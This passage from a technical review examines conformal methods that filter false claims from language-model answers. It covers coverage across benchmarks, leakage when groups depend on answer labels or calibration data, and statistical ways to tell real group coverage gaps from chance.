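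Ambiguity is another possible source of disagreement among samples. "What is the capital of South Africa?" has three defensible answers, and a model that knows all three may give different ones each time. Two of the six benchmarks, AmbigQA and AmbigInst, mix ambiguous and clear items. Azizi gives coverage for each combination of model and benchmark, with a 90% target, but doesn't separate the ambiguous items from the clear ones:

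| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (instructions, some ambiguous) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ (Google searches) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA (Google searches, some ambiguous) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA (entities) | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

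Coverage was lowest on the benchmarks that test obscure facts. The closest comparison for ambiguity is between OpenNQ and AmbigQA, which draw on the same collection of Google searches. Neither has consistently lower coverage. They have 90 and 60 test questions, respectively, so a difference of several points could easily be chance.

These figures also depend on the software that decides whether two answers match. Replacing the text encoder with a more permissive one raised the share of matchable PopQA questions for Qwen3-8B from 54% to 76%, even though the sampled answers were the same.

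Sampling doesn't yet give a usable label for ambiguity either. Azizi splits entropy into disagreement between rewordings of a question, which should reflect ambiguity, and disagreement within each rewording, which should reflect missing knowledge. Disagreement between rewordings ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one only 53% to 63% of the time. A group chosen by this measure would include many clear questions, so testing whether ambiguity affects coverage requires questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

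## Variables that use the label or the calibration data

A system can estimate how hard a question is by sampling answers, but it needs an answer key to tell whether the model answered correctly. Only calibration prompts come with a key, so a conditioning variable that depends on the key, even indirectly, can make coverage look better in calibration than it is on new prompts.

### Four levels of availability

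| What the variable needs | Examples | Available for a new prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | Language, length, embedding cluster, predicted topic | Yes, before the model answers |
| An outside lookup | Page views, number of Wikidata properties | Yes, if the prompt leads to the right entry |
| The model's responses | Number of claims, answer entropy, mean verifier loss | Yes, after sampling |
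| The reference answer | Whether the answer is right, number of false claims | No |

A variable from any of the first three rows is valid if a rule fixed in advance computes it the same way for calibration prompts and new ones, because the prompts then remain exchangeable. Cherian and colleagues used variables from all three rows: question length, page views and the mean claim score of the response.

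The same language model can belong in two rows. It is a verifier if it scores an answer without the reference answer, and a system can then run it on any new prompt. If it is also given the reference answer, it is a grader, and its output is available only for calibration prompts. Ye and colleagues use only a verifier to form their groups.

A variable computed by lookup can also leak calibration data if the collection searched contains the calibration prompts. Suppose the variable is the distance from a prompt to the most similar prompt with a checked answer. The distance is zero for every calibration prompt, because its closest match is itself, but greater than zero for almost every new prompt. The collection therefore has to be separate from the calibration set.

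### A group that looks perfect in calibration

Suppose each answer consists of one claim, so the filter either shows the answer or withholds it. The target coverage is 95%. Of 1,000 calibration answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Someone defines the "easy" group as the answers this model got right and the "hard" group as the rest.

The easy group contains no wrong answers, so its threshold is as low as possible and the filter shows every answer in it. Coverage in calibration is 100%. The hard group contains only wrong answers, and its threshold lets about 5% of them through.

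For a new answer, nobody knows which group applies, so the system uses a predictor. It sends 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones to "easy". For 1,000 new answers with the same mix, the result is:

| Group | In calibration | In use | Failures in use | Coverage in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 right | 560 right, 60 wrong | 60 | 90.3% |
| Hard | 300 wrong | 140 right, 240 wrong | About 12 | 96.8% |

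In the easy group, 60 of 620 answers fail, almost twice the permitted rate. Overall coverage is about 93%, so the system also misses the marginal target, which a single threshold would have met. The count of 12 failures in the hard group depends on the predictor's errors being unrelated to the claim scores. If the wrong answers it labels "easy" have the highest scores, fewer than 12 fail in the hard group, but the easy group still has 60 failures.

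Removing wrong answers from the calibration set is worse still. With only the 700 right answers left, the filter would show every answer to everyone, and coverage would be 70%. Vellore and Jha (2026) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* that this kind of filtering breaks exchangeability. Their own method scores a text by its distance to training examples of each class, and it discards the training examples that the model got wrong. This is harmless because those examples only help to define the score, and the calibration set stays complete.

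### Calibrating on the predicted group

The fix is to run the predictor on the calibration answers too and group them by its predictions, ignoring the true groups. The predicted easy group then contains 560 right and 60 wrong calibration answers, just like the group the filter will be applied to in use. Its threshold is the 590th smallest of the 620 conformity scores. The 560 right answers have the lowest possible score, so the threshold falls at the 30th of the 60 wrong ones. The filter withholds 30 wrong answers and lets 30 through, so coverage is 95.2%. It also withholds any right answer whose claim score is below the new threshold, a loss that did not show up in the original calibration.

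The predictor must be trained on data other than the calibration set. Otherwise, it may memorise which calibration answers were wrong. It would then sort those answers into groups almost perfectly but still make its usual errors on new ones, and the original problem would return.

The same repair works for any topic classifier, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for the true topic. Suppose the classifier labels 80% of medical questions as medical and puts the rest in a group with a looser threshold. If coverage is 90% for the correctly labelled questions and 75% for the rest, coverage for all medical questions is 87%.

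Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, describe a way to cover the true group even when nobody can observe who belongs to it. Applied to prompts, it would put the probability of membership, p(X), into the feature map instead of a yes-or-no prediction. The balance equation for this feature is

E[p(X)(1{covered} − (1 − α))] = 0.

Suppose that, among prompts with the same X, group members and non-members have the same chance of coverage. Then replacing p(X) with the true membership indicator does not change the average, so the equation gives the target coverage for the true group.

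This requires accurate probabilities. Bairaktari and colleagues assume in their proof that the probabilities are known, and estimate them with a classifier in their experiments. In one experiment, they predicted people's incomes in 31 US states without using the state as an input. Their method had a smaller average coverage gap across states than a single threshold did. In another experiment, on toxic online comments, their method had the smallest average gap only when the calibration set had more than about 500 comments per group.

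The method cannot help with a group like "questions the model got wrong". Two answers can have identical features, but only the wrong one can fail, so group membership contains a lot of information about coverage that is not in X.

### Labels that come from the answer indirectly

Leakage is harder to notice when a variable's name doesn't suggest that it depends on the answer. For example, a dataset might sort its questions into "people", "places" and "dates" according to the correct answer. "What is Lake Constance named after?" would go under "places" if the answer key lists a town, but someone who sees only the question might expect a person. Popularity also leaks information about the answer if it is measured for the entity in the answer.

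Many question-answering datasets also record the article that contains the answer, often called the gold article. Grouping questions by that article's page views can put the same question in different groups during calibration and deployment, although it avoids the work of linking names to pages. For example, if a question asks which Nobel laureate was born in a certain village, the gold article may be the laureate's page, which has many thousands of views, so the question would be grouped as "popular" during calibration. A new user's question names only the village, so the deployed filter would use the village page's views and group the question as "obscure".

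Source labels can record how the answer key was made. In K-QA, for example, physicians wrote the reference answers for one part and a language model wrote them for the other.

You can catch all these cases by deleting the reference answers, the gold articles and every other annotation from a copy of the calibration set, then trying to compute the variable from what is left. If the software fails or the values change, the variable depends on something a new prompt will lack. Running the deployed software on raw calibration prompts also fixes most such variables, because it replaces the annotated value with the one the filter will use.

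### Cutoffs taken from the calibration prompts

A variable can be available for every new prompt and still depend on the calibration data through its group boundaries. For TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues define the hard group as the top 7.5% of prompts on a score that combines their ranks by answer entropy and verifier loss. This rule uses no answer labels, but its cutoff depends partly on the calibration prompts and not on the new prompt, so it doesn't treat the two in exactly the same way.

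Setting the cutoff from the calibration data can lower coverage only very slightly. Suppose there is a single difficulty measure, 1,000 independently drawn calibration prompts, and a cutoff equal to the 76th highest value. The 75 calibration prompts above the cutoff and any new prompt that lands there are independent draws from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable. The only exception is the prompt exactly on the cutoff. If it counts as part of the hard group, coverage there can fall below the target by at most α/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration prompts above the cutoff. With a 70% target, this is 0.3/76, or about 0.4 percentage points. When the score combines two rankings, a few prompts near the cutoff may change groups instead of one, but the effect is still small unless the group is tiny.

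Two changes would remove even this error. One is to include the new prompt when computing the ranks and the cutoff, so that it has the same influence as every calibration prompt. The other is to compute the cutoff from a separate set of prompts. The rule needs no answer labels, so these prompts could come from last week's traffic without any fact-checking. The same applies to clusters of embeddings. Ye and colleagues' rule would still need sampled answers and verifier calls for each of these prompts.

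Labels can also influence which rule is chosen. Ye and colleagues say that their TriviaQA feature map gave the best overall trade-off they found, and measuring that trade-off requires the answer key. If they compared feature maps on the same answers they used for calibration or the final test, the reported coverage is probably a little too good, even though the chosen rule itself uses no labels.

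### Groups fitted to the calibration scores

Conformity scores depend on which claims are false, so a grouping fitted to them uses the labels. The algorithm can group together calibration prompts whose scores are low partly by chance. The threshold for that group is then too low for new prompts, whose scores did not influence the grouping.

*Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI* (Kim, O'Hagan and Ročková, 2024) presents a method that limits this damage. The method fits a decision tree to the calibration scores, treats each leaf as a group, and computes the group's threshold from the same scores. An ordinary tree puts its boundaries wherever they best separate the observed data, so one more prompt can shift them. This method's tree can split a feature only at fixed midpoints, and it chooses the split that most reduces the distance between the highest and lowest scores within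 groups. A new prompt seldom changes the tree unless its score would be the highest or lowest in its group.

In a group of m prompts, the chance of that is roughly 2/m. Kim and colleagues prove that coverage in each group falls short of the target by at most 2/m plus a second term, which is small if the groups can comfortably exceed their minimum size. The minimum size therefore matters a great deal:

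- They asked GPT-4o to guess which US state a legislator represents from two numbers that summarise the legislator's voting record. Each group had at least 200 legislators, so 2/m is one percentage point.
- They also asked it to diagnose skin diseases from symptoms. Groups could have as few as ten patients, so 2/m is 20 points. With a 90% target, the theorem guarantees 70% at best.

The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. Kim and colleagues tested the method on two simulated and six real datasets with numerical outcomes, a 90% target and groups of at least 20. The bound allows a shortfall of 10 points or more, but overall coverage averaged 88% and ranged from 86% to 90%. A rival method that fitted a tree to half of the calibration data and calibrated on the other half averaged 90%. Reusing the data seems to have lowered overall coverage by about two points, although these figures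 don't show coverage within each group.

That bound applies only to this kind of tree. A neural network that can fit any boundary could separate the right calibration answers from the wrong ones almost perfectly, which would recreate the perfect-looking easy group.

The simplest protection is to split the checked prompts, using one part to determine the groups and the rest to determine the thresholds. Once the groups are fixed, the second part and the new prompt are exchangeable, no matter how the first part was used. *Beyond Procedure* describes this split for clustering labels. Cherian and colleagues used a similar split for other learned parts of their method. They learned the claim score and the target level for each question from 1,421 medical questions, and kept the rest for calibration and testing.

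Learning the groups from separate prompts leaves less data for calibration. Suppose there are 1,000 checked prompts and ten equal groups. If the groups are fixed in advance, each threshold is set from 100 prompts, and a group's coverage varies by about 3.0 percentage points from one calibration sample to another. If 300 of the prompts are used to learn the groups, each threshold is set from 70, and the variation rises to 3.5 points. That increase is modest, and the split keeps the guarantee valid, but it is worthwhile only if the learned groups are better than the ones already available.

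### Groups chosen because they failed

Someone may leave the boundaries alone and use the calibration results only to decide which groups get their own threshold. This also breaks the guarantee. Suppose 20 topics have identical score distributions, each has 40 calibration prompts, and a single threshold covers exactly 90% of every topic. By chance, some topics will still show more failures in calibration than others. A topic's own threshold would be the 37th smallest of its 40 scores:

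| Failures in calibration with the single threshold | Average coverage of new prompts with the topic's own threshold |
|---|---|
| 8 of 40 | 96% |
| 4 of 40 | 92% |
| 1 of 40 | 83% |

If all 20 topics get their own thresholds, these errors balance out, and average coverage is just over 90%. If only the topics with many failures get their own, the filter deletes more text than it needs to. Relaxing the threshold only for topics that had few failures, to keep more of their text, is dangerous. With 20 topics, one or two will probably have at most one failure, and about 17% of answers on those topics would fail under their new thresholds.

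*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* describes a way to select groups without setting data aside. It treats the new input symmetrically:

1. Pretend that the new input has a particular label, and add it to the calibration set.
2. For every input in this enlarged set, build a prediction set from all the others and record whether it contains the label.
3. For each sensitive attribute, such as sex or age group, find the group with the highest failure rate. Select the attribute whose worst group fails most often, if a statistical test suggests that the failure rate is above α.
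4. Repeat this for every possible label of the new input.
5. Combine the ordinary prediction set with the sets calibrated for the selected groups.

The true label is one of those tried in step 4. When it is tried, the new input influences the selection exactly as much as each calibration input does, so the exchangeability argument still applies. The final set always contains the ordinary set, so the selection can only add labels, and the method never relaxes a threshold for a group that happened to do well.

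A claim filter has no list of labels to try, but it could try every possible conformity score for the new answer. An answer with 24 claims has at most 25 possible scores, one for each claim that could be the highest-scoring false claim and one for the case where no claim is false. The filter would have to redo the grouping for each possible score and use the highest one that passes, as in the method of Gibbs and colleagues. If fitting the groups is slow, a separate fold is more practical.

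### Why classification can condition on the true class

In classification, researchers often calibrate a separate threshold for each true class, even though the class of a new input is unknown. This only appears to break the rule against using the answer, because the method tests every candidate label separately. As Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it, the method compares each candidate's score only with the scores of calibration examples that truly belong to that class.

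For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the method decides whether B belongs in the set by looking at calibration questions whose correct answer was B. Suppose there are 99 of them, and in seven the correct answer had a score at least as bad as B's score on the new question. The formula that Vellore and Jha use gives B a p-value of (7 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.08. With a 90% target, the method rejects candidates with a p-value of 0.1 or less, so it leaves B out. It tests A, C and D in the same way, each against the calibration questions for which that option was correct.

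If the correct answer is B, the test for B uses the right comparison group and wrongly rejects B at most 10% of the time. The other three tests affect only how many wrong options are included in the set. Coverage therefore holds for questions with each answer letter, even though the correct answer isn't known in advance. This could be useful for a model that tends to favour the first option.

In the version that *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes, a rare class with too few calibration examples for a finite threshold is included in every prediction set, which makes the sets larger. Ding and colleagues merge classes with similar scores largely to avoid this problem.

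Groups can also combine the label with features of the input. For online comments, Bairaktari and colleagues use groups that pair a demographic attribute with a label, such as "toxic comments that mention a religion". The method uses the threshold for toxic comments when it tests the label "toxic" and the one for non-toxic comments when it tests "not toxic".

The same idea can make some variables based on the correct answer usable when a system returns several candidate answers. For example, if the variable is the type of answer, the system can test a candidate that names a person against the threshold for questions whose answer is a person, and a candidate that names a place against the threshold for places. If the correct candidate is among the samples, it gets the right threshold. The types must come from a fixed rule that gives every correct wording of an answer the same type.

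Claim filtering can't avoid the problem this way. Its unknown label is the list of which claims are false, and the filter returns a single text rather than a set of possible lists. That text has to be free of false claims whatever the true list is. A filter could calibrate one threshold on answers with false claims and another on answers without, but it would have to apply the stricter one to every new answer. In the earlier example, the filter would calibrate on the 300 wrong answers alone and use that threshold for every answer. About 15 of the wrong answers would get through, so coverage would be 98.5% instead of 95%, and the filter would withhold more right answers than necessary.

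One can treat each claim as a separate classification problem with the labels "true" and "false". Calibrating on false claims can then ensure that only 5% of them survive on average. But this guarantee applies to individual claims rather than whole answers, so an answer that starts with many false claims is still more likely to keep at least one.

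## Telling a real coverage gap from chance and arbitrary grouping

Even a grouping free of leakage can suggest a coverage failure where there is none. Every test set is a sample, so measuring coverage in enough groups will turn up one that looks bad by chance.

### The worst of 77 groups

Suppose a filter truly covers 90% of prompts in each of 77 separate groups, and an auditor tests 60 prompts from each. Measured coverage in one group then has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/60), or about 3.9 percentage points. About 30 groups will have measured coverage below 90%, and the lowest will be about 80% on average. If the auditor reports only that group, the filter will appear to fail on about 20% of prompts, twice the permitted rate, even though it meets the target in every group.

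A worst-group figure therefore means little unless we compare it with the lowest figure expected by chance. Here, the worst group's coverage would be 75% or lower by chance in only about one audit in twenty, so a result of 73% would be good evidence of a real gap, but 80% would be no evidence of one.

Giving each group its own threshold can lower the worst group's measured coverage. If each threshold is set from 60 calibration prompts, the coverage guarantee holds in every group, but the thresholds also vary by chance. The lowest measured coverage among the 77 groups is then about 74% on average. Part of that shortfall is real for users in a group with an unlucky threshold, but it comes from the small calibration sets and isn't evidence of a difference between the groups.

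Software can also create a coverage failure in groups too small for a finite threshold. Zhong and colleagues show that if a program uses the largest calibration score instead of an infinite threshold, coverage is n/(n + 1), which is only 80% with four calibration prompts.

Chance also inflates the average gap, because taking absolute values turns every random deviation into a positive number. In the example with one threshold, the average gap would be about 3 points even though every true gap is zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of differences between groups exaggerate them in this way, especially when some groups are small. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) adds that the exaggeration depends on the grouping, so these summaries cannot be used to compare two groupings fairly. If the same 4,620 prompts were sorted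 into ten groups of 462, the average gap would be about 1.1 points by chance.

### When the groups overlap

If two groups of 60 have 30 prompts in common, the chance deviations in their coverage have a correlation of 0.5. Overlap therefore leaves fewer independent chances for a large deviation, and the lowest coverage among 77 groups is usually less extreme than in the example. The 77 attribute groups of Liu and Wu overlap heavily and are all larger than 60, so 80% would be the wrong benchmark for them.

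Overlap between groups can also make one failure look like several. If coverage is poor only for women who are athletes, the groups "women" and "athletes" may both show low coverage. Removing the worst group's prompts and measuring the others again helps show whether their gaps are separate.

### Comparing with random groups

A simulation gives the right benchmark for any set of groups:

1. Record whether the output met its promise for each test prompt.
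2. Shuffle these records among the prompts, leaving every prompt in its groups.
3. Compute the worst-group coverage and the average gap.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled figures are as bad as the real ones.

Shuffling the records preserves any overlap between groups. If the groups don't overlap, it is equivalent to drawing random partitions of the same sizes. When group sizes differ, the smallest group usually has the most extreme result, so it is better to divide each gap by its standard error before looking for the worst. If the test contains translations of the same questions, the records should move only between versions of the same question.

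Rubashevskii and colleagues had 300 answers in each of eight categories and an 80% coverage target. By a rough calculation, a single threshold would give an average gap of about 1.7 points and a worst category of about 77% even if coverage were unrelated to category. The actual figures were 3.6 points and 73% for Mistral, and 6.5 points and 65% for Gemma. Coverage therefore does differ between categories for both models, but Mistral's 78% for events and 79% for cities could easily be due to chance.

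Averaging over 100 random splits doesn't remove this kind of chance, because every split reuses the same 2,400 answers. If the 300 landmarks in the dataset happen to be harder than landmarks in general, they are harder in every split. Giving landmarks their own threshold would appear to fix the problem, because some of these 300 would be used to set the threshold for the others. Eight random groups would also show a gap of about 1.7 points that almost disappears once each group has its own threshold, so correcting a gap this way doesn't prove that it was real.

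The workshop report also gives a formula that corrects the spread in coverage across groups for chance. It subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured values and sets negative results to zero. For Mistral's eight categories, this reduces the standard deviation from about 4.4 points to 3.7. Gemma's hardly changes, falling from 8.0 points to 7.7.

### Finding a group on one fold and measuring it on another

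The simplest way to avoid mistaking chance for a real gap is to measure coverage on new data. The auditor searches for groups with low coverage in one part of the test set, called a fold, and measures only those groups in another. In the example of 77 groups, the one with 80% coverage in the first fold would average 90% in the second.

This also reduces the number of groups that need a formal test. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm, here 5%, by the number of groups tested. With 60 prompts per group and a 90% target, it requires:

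| Groups tested | Failures needed to report a gap | Measured coverage | Chance of detecting a group with 80% true coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 11 | 82% | 68% |
| 3, found on another fold | 12 | 80% | 55% |
| 77 | 16 | 73% | 13% |

The last column shows why auditing many small groups works poorly. A group that fails at twice the permitted rate would usually go undetected, so finding no significant gap among the 77 groups would be weak evidence that coverage is adequate in all of them. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of test points per group to measure coverage to within about a percentage point. With 300 prompts in a group, the standard deviation of measured coverage is 1.7 points.

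The count has to include groups from abandoned attempts. Someone who tries five encoders, each with 5, 10, 20 and 40 clusters, has looked at 375 groups, even if the final report describes only ten.

### Changing the encoder, the seed and the number of clusters

Clusters need a further check, because rerunning the algorithm can move their boundaries. Cluster 4 in one run may have no counterpart in the next, so the auditor tracks individual prompts instead, recording in each run the coverage of each prompt's cluster, calculated without that prompt's own result. If a set of tax questions lands in poorly covered clusters in 19 of 20 runs, the low coverage doesn't depend on one choice of boundary. It probably does if they land there in only six.

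Agreement between runs is not enough to rule out chance, because all the runs use the same outcomes, and a few unlucky prompts with similar wording will stay close together under most encoders. The questions that keep appearing therefore need a new test on the second fold. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared four encoders and showed that their correction worked for named categories with each one, but they didn't test whether clusters are stable.

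### Grading on a variable that the threshold did not use

A threshold fitted to difficulty will usually look good when someone measures coverage by difficulty. Cross-grading means measuring it on another variable. Suppose the target is 90%, and 1,000 test prompts divide evenly into easy and hard. A fifth of each half are legal questions:

| Prompts | Number | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, threshold fitted to difficulty |
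|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, legal | 100 | 88% | 82% |
| Easy, other | 400 | 98% | 92% |
| Hard, legal | 100 | 76% | 82% |
| Hard, other | 400 | 86% | 92% |
| All easy | 500 | 96% | 90% |
| All hard | 500 | 84% | 90% |
| All legal | 200 | 82% | 82% |
| All other | 800 | 92% | 92% |

Adjusting for difficulty raises worst-group coverage from 84% to 90% when questions are grouped by difficulty, but doesn't change coverage when they are grouped by topic. The difficulty estimate doesn't capture whatever makes false claims about law score highly, so the adjustment only shifts failures from hard legal questions to easy ones. With 200 legal questions, an 8-point shortfall is almost four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

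Some published tests of conditional coverage are harder than others. Rubashevskii and colleagues fitted thresholds to embeddings and then measured coverage on categories they had not used in fitting. Ye and colleagues mostly measured coverage across groups defined by the same variable they had used for fitting. On Flickr8k, a set of captioned photographs, their full set with a safety margin had 95% coverage in the worst group, compared with 85% for a single threshold and a target of 97%. But the groups were five bins of mean verifier loss, which they also used to set the threshold. Grouping the photographs by subject would have made the test more informative.

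A grading variable is used only to measure coverage, so it doesn't have to be available for new prompts and can be something like topic labels an annotator wrote by hand. But it must not depend on the outcome. Braun and colleagues give the example of a 90% interval for an outcome that follows a bell curve. A group made of the most extreme outcomes can have zero coverage, even though the interval has the correct coverage for every input. Grouping answers by their number of false claims would create the same illusion of a coverage gap.

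If the legal questions fail the coverage check, the obvious fix is to add an indicator for them to Φ(X). Topic can then no longer serve as an independent check, so it helps to keep at least one other variable out of Φ(X) for that purpose.

### Searching for the worst slab

Named variables can all miss the region where coverage fails. *Knowing what you know* (2020) introduced a search that needs no names. It looks at slabs, which are sets of inputs of the form

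a ≤ vᵀx ≤ b,

where x is the list of an input's features and v is a list of weights. With question length and page views as features, a slab could contain long questions about people with few views. The method draws 1,000 random lists of weights. For each one, it finds the interval from a to b with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a chosen share of the test set. The lowest result overall is the worst-slab coverage.

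This measure has the same problem as picking the worst of 77 groups, but with far more groups. Braun and colleagues computed it for two sets of predictions, with a 90% target and 1,500 test points. It was 74% for predictions with a serious failure and 79% for predictions with correct coverage at every input, so it showed an 11-point gap in the second set where none existed. The measure was still too pessimistic with 50,000 test points.

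*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) finds the slab with the lowest coverage on part of the test data, for example 25%, and measures its coverage on the rest. If predictions have 90% coverage everywhere, they score 90% on average, even when the search is poor. A good score is only weak evidence that coverage holds everywhere, because the region where it fails may not be shaped like a slab. A search of 1,000 random directions may also miss the one along which coverage fails, since each embedding has hundreds of dimensions.

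### Letting a classifier look for the failure

Braun and colleagues' classifier test avoids fixed shapes. To use all the test data, they split it into five folds and predict coverage in each with a classifier trained on the other four. Their recommended measure, called L1-ERT, uses only whether the predicted coverage is above or below the target. For each prompt, with Z = 1 if the output is covered and 0 otherwise, it records

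- Z − (1 − α) if the prediction is above the target;
- (1 − α) − Z if the prediction is below it.

The average of these numbers estimates the average gap. Suppose the classifier predicts low coverage for 200 of 1,000 prompts, and their actual coverage is 78%, compared with 93% for the rest. These differ from a 90% target by 12 and 3 points, so the estimated average gap is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 points.

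The classifier predicts the direction of the gap before the outcomes are known, whereas the ordinary average gap takes the absolute value afterwards. As a result, a useless classifier scores about zero, sometimes less, and even a weak one can produce a false gap only through sampling error. In the simulation with correct coverage at every input, the result was −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9.

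The choice of classifier strongly affects how large a gap is found. Braun and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets with numerical outcomes. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered on average 69% of the largest gap that any method found, and clusters recovered 34%. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses logistic regression, which detects only linear patterns, and notes that its result does not rule out other patterns. For example, logistic regression on question length could miss a failure that affects both the shortest and the longest questions.

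In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train a classifier to predict coverage. Their index is the average absolute difference between its predictions and the target, and they report shortfalls and excesses separately. They also report the share of inputs with predicted coverage below the target and the average shortfall among them, which would be 20% and 12 points in the example if the predictions were accurate. These figures describe the failure more fully than a single number. But random errors in the predictions tend to raise their index and lower L1-ERT, so L1-ERT is the safer evidence that a gap exists.

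No published study appears to have applied either slabs or these classifiers to language-model answers. The November 2026 paper *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* still tests such measures on images and tables of numbers. Braun and colleagues suggest running a standard classifier on text embeddings or using a classifier built for text, but they tried neither. With 1,000 checked answers and a 90% target, L1-ERT would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, small enough to detect gaps like those in Gemma's categories. Someone could then read the prompts with low predicted coverage, define a named group by what they have in common, and test that group's coverage on new data.

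### What the grouping costs

A real gap may still be expensive to close, and a fair price comparison requires equal overall coverage. Any filter can keep more text by covering fewer prompts. The table shows Rubashevskii and colleagues' results for Gemma with an 80% target, averaged over the eight categories:

| Method | Overall coverage | Average gap (points) | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80.0% | 6.5 | 17.0% |
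| Thresholds from embeddings | 80.1% | 0.9 | 17.6% |
| Separate threshold per category | 80.1% | 0.5 | 17.7% |
| Method of Cherian and colleagues | 82.1% | 2.1 | 11.4% |

The first three methods all have 80% overall coverage, so their retention can be compared directly. Among them, closing the gap did not reduce average retention. The last method's overall coverage is two percentage points higher, which explains part of its loss of text. A fair comparison would lower its target until its overall coverage was also 80%.

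Sets of answers need the same adjustment. These are Ye and colleagues' results on TriviaQA:

| Method | Target | Overall coverage | Worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 1.08 |
| Fitted threshold without the conformal correction | 75% | 74.7% | 74.0% | 1.22 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, truncated set | 75% | 72.7% | 65.2% | 1.03 |
| Conditional Factuality Control, truncated set | 80% | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 |

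At the 75% target, the truncated set covers fewer prompts overall than the single threshold, although it looks smaller and fairer. Interpolating between its two rows gives about 1.14 answers per set at 74.9% coverage, slightly more than the single threshold gives. The improvement of nearly 9 points in the worst group therefore requires slightly larger sets. The fitted threshold requires sets that are a little larger still and improves the worst group by 17 points.

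To compare any two groupings, one can run each at several coverage targets, plot overall coverage against retention or set size, and compare the curves at the same coverage. Adding random groups of the same sizes shows how much of the lower retention or larger set size comes from dividing the calibration data.

When the correct answer is missing from the samples, a set built from them cannot include it, however loose the threshold. Azizi studied this problem. It is worth measuring how often this happens in each group before loosening the threshold, because a looser threshold would only add wrong answers for those questions.
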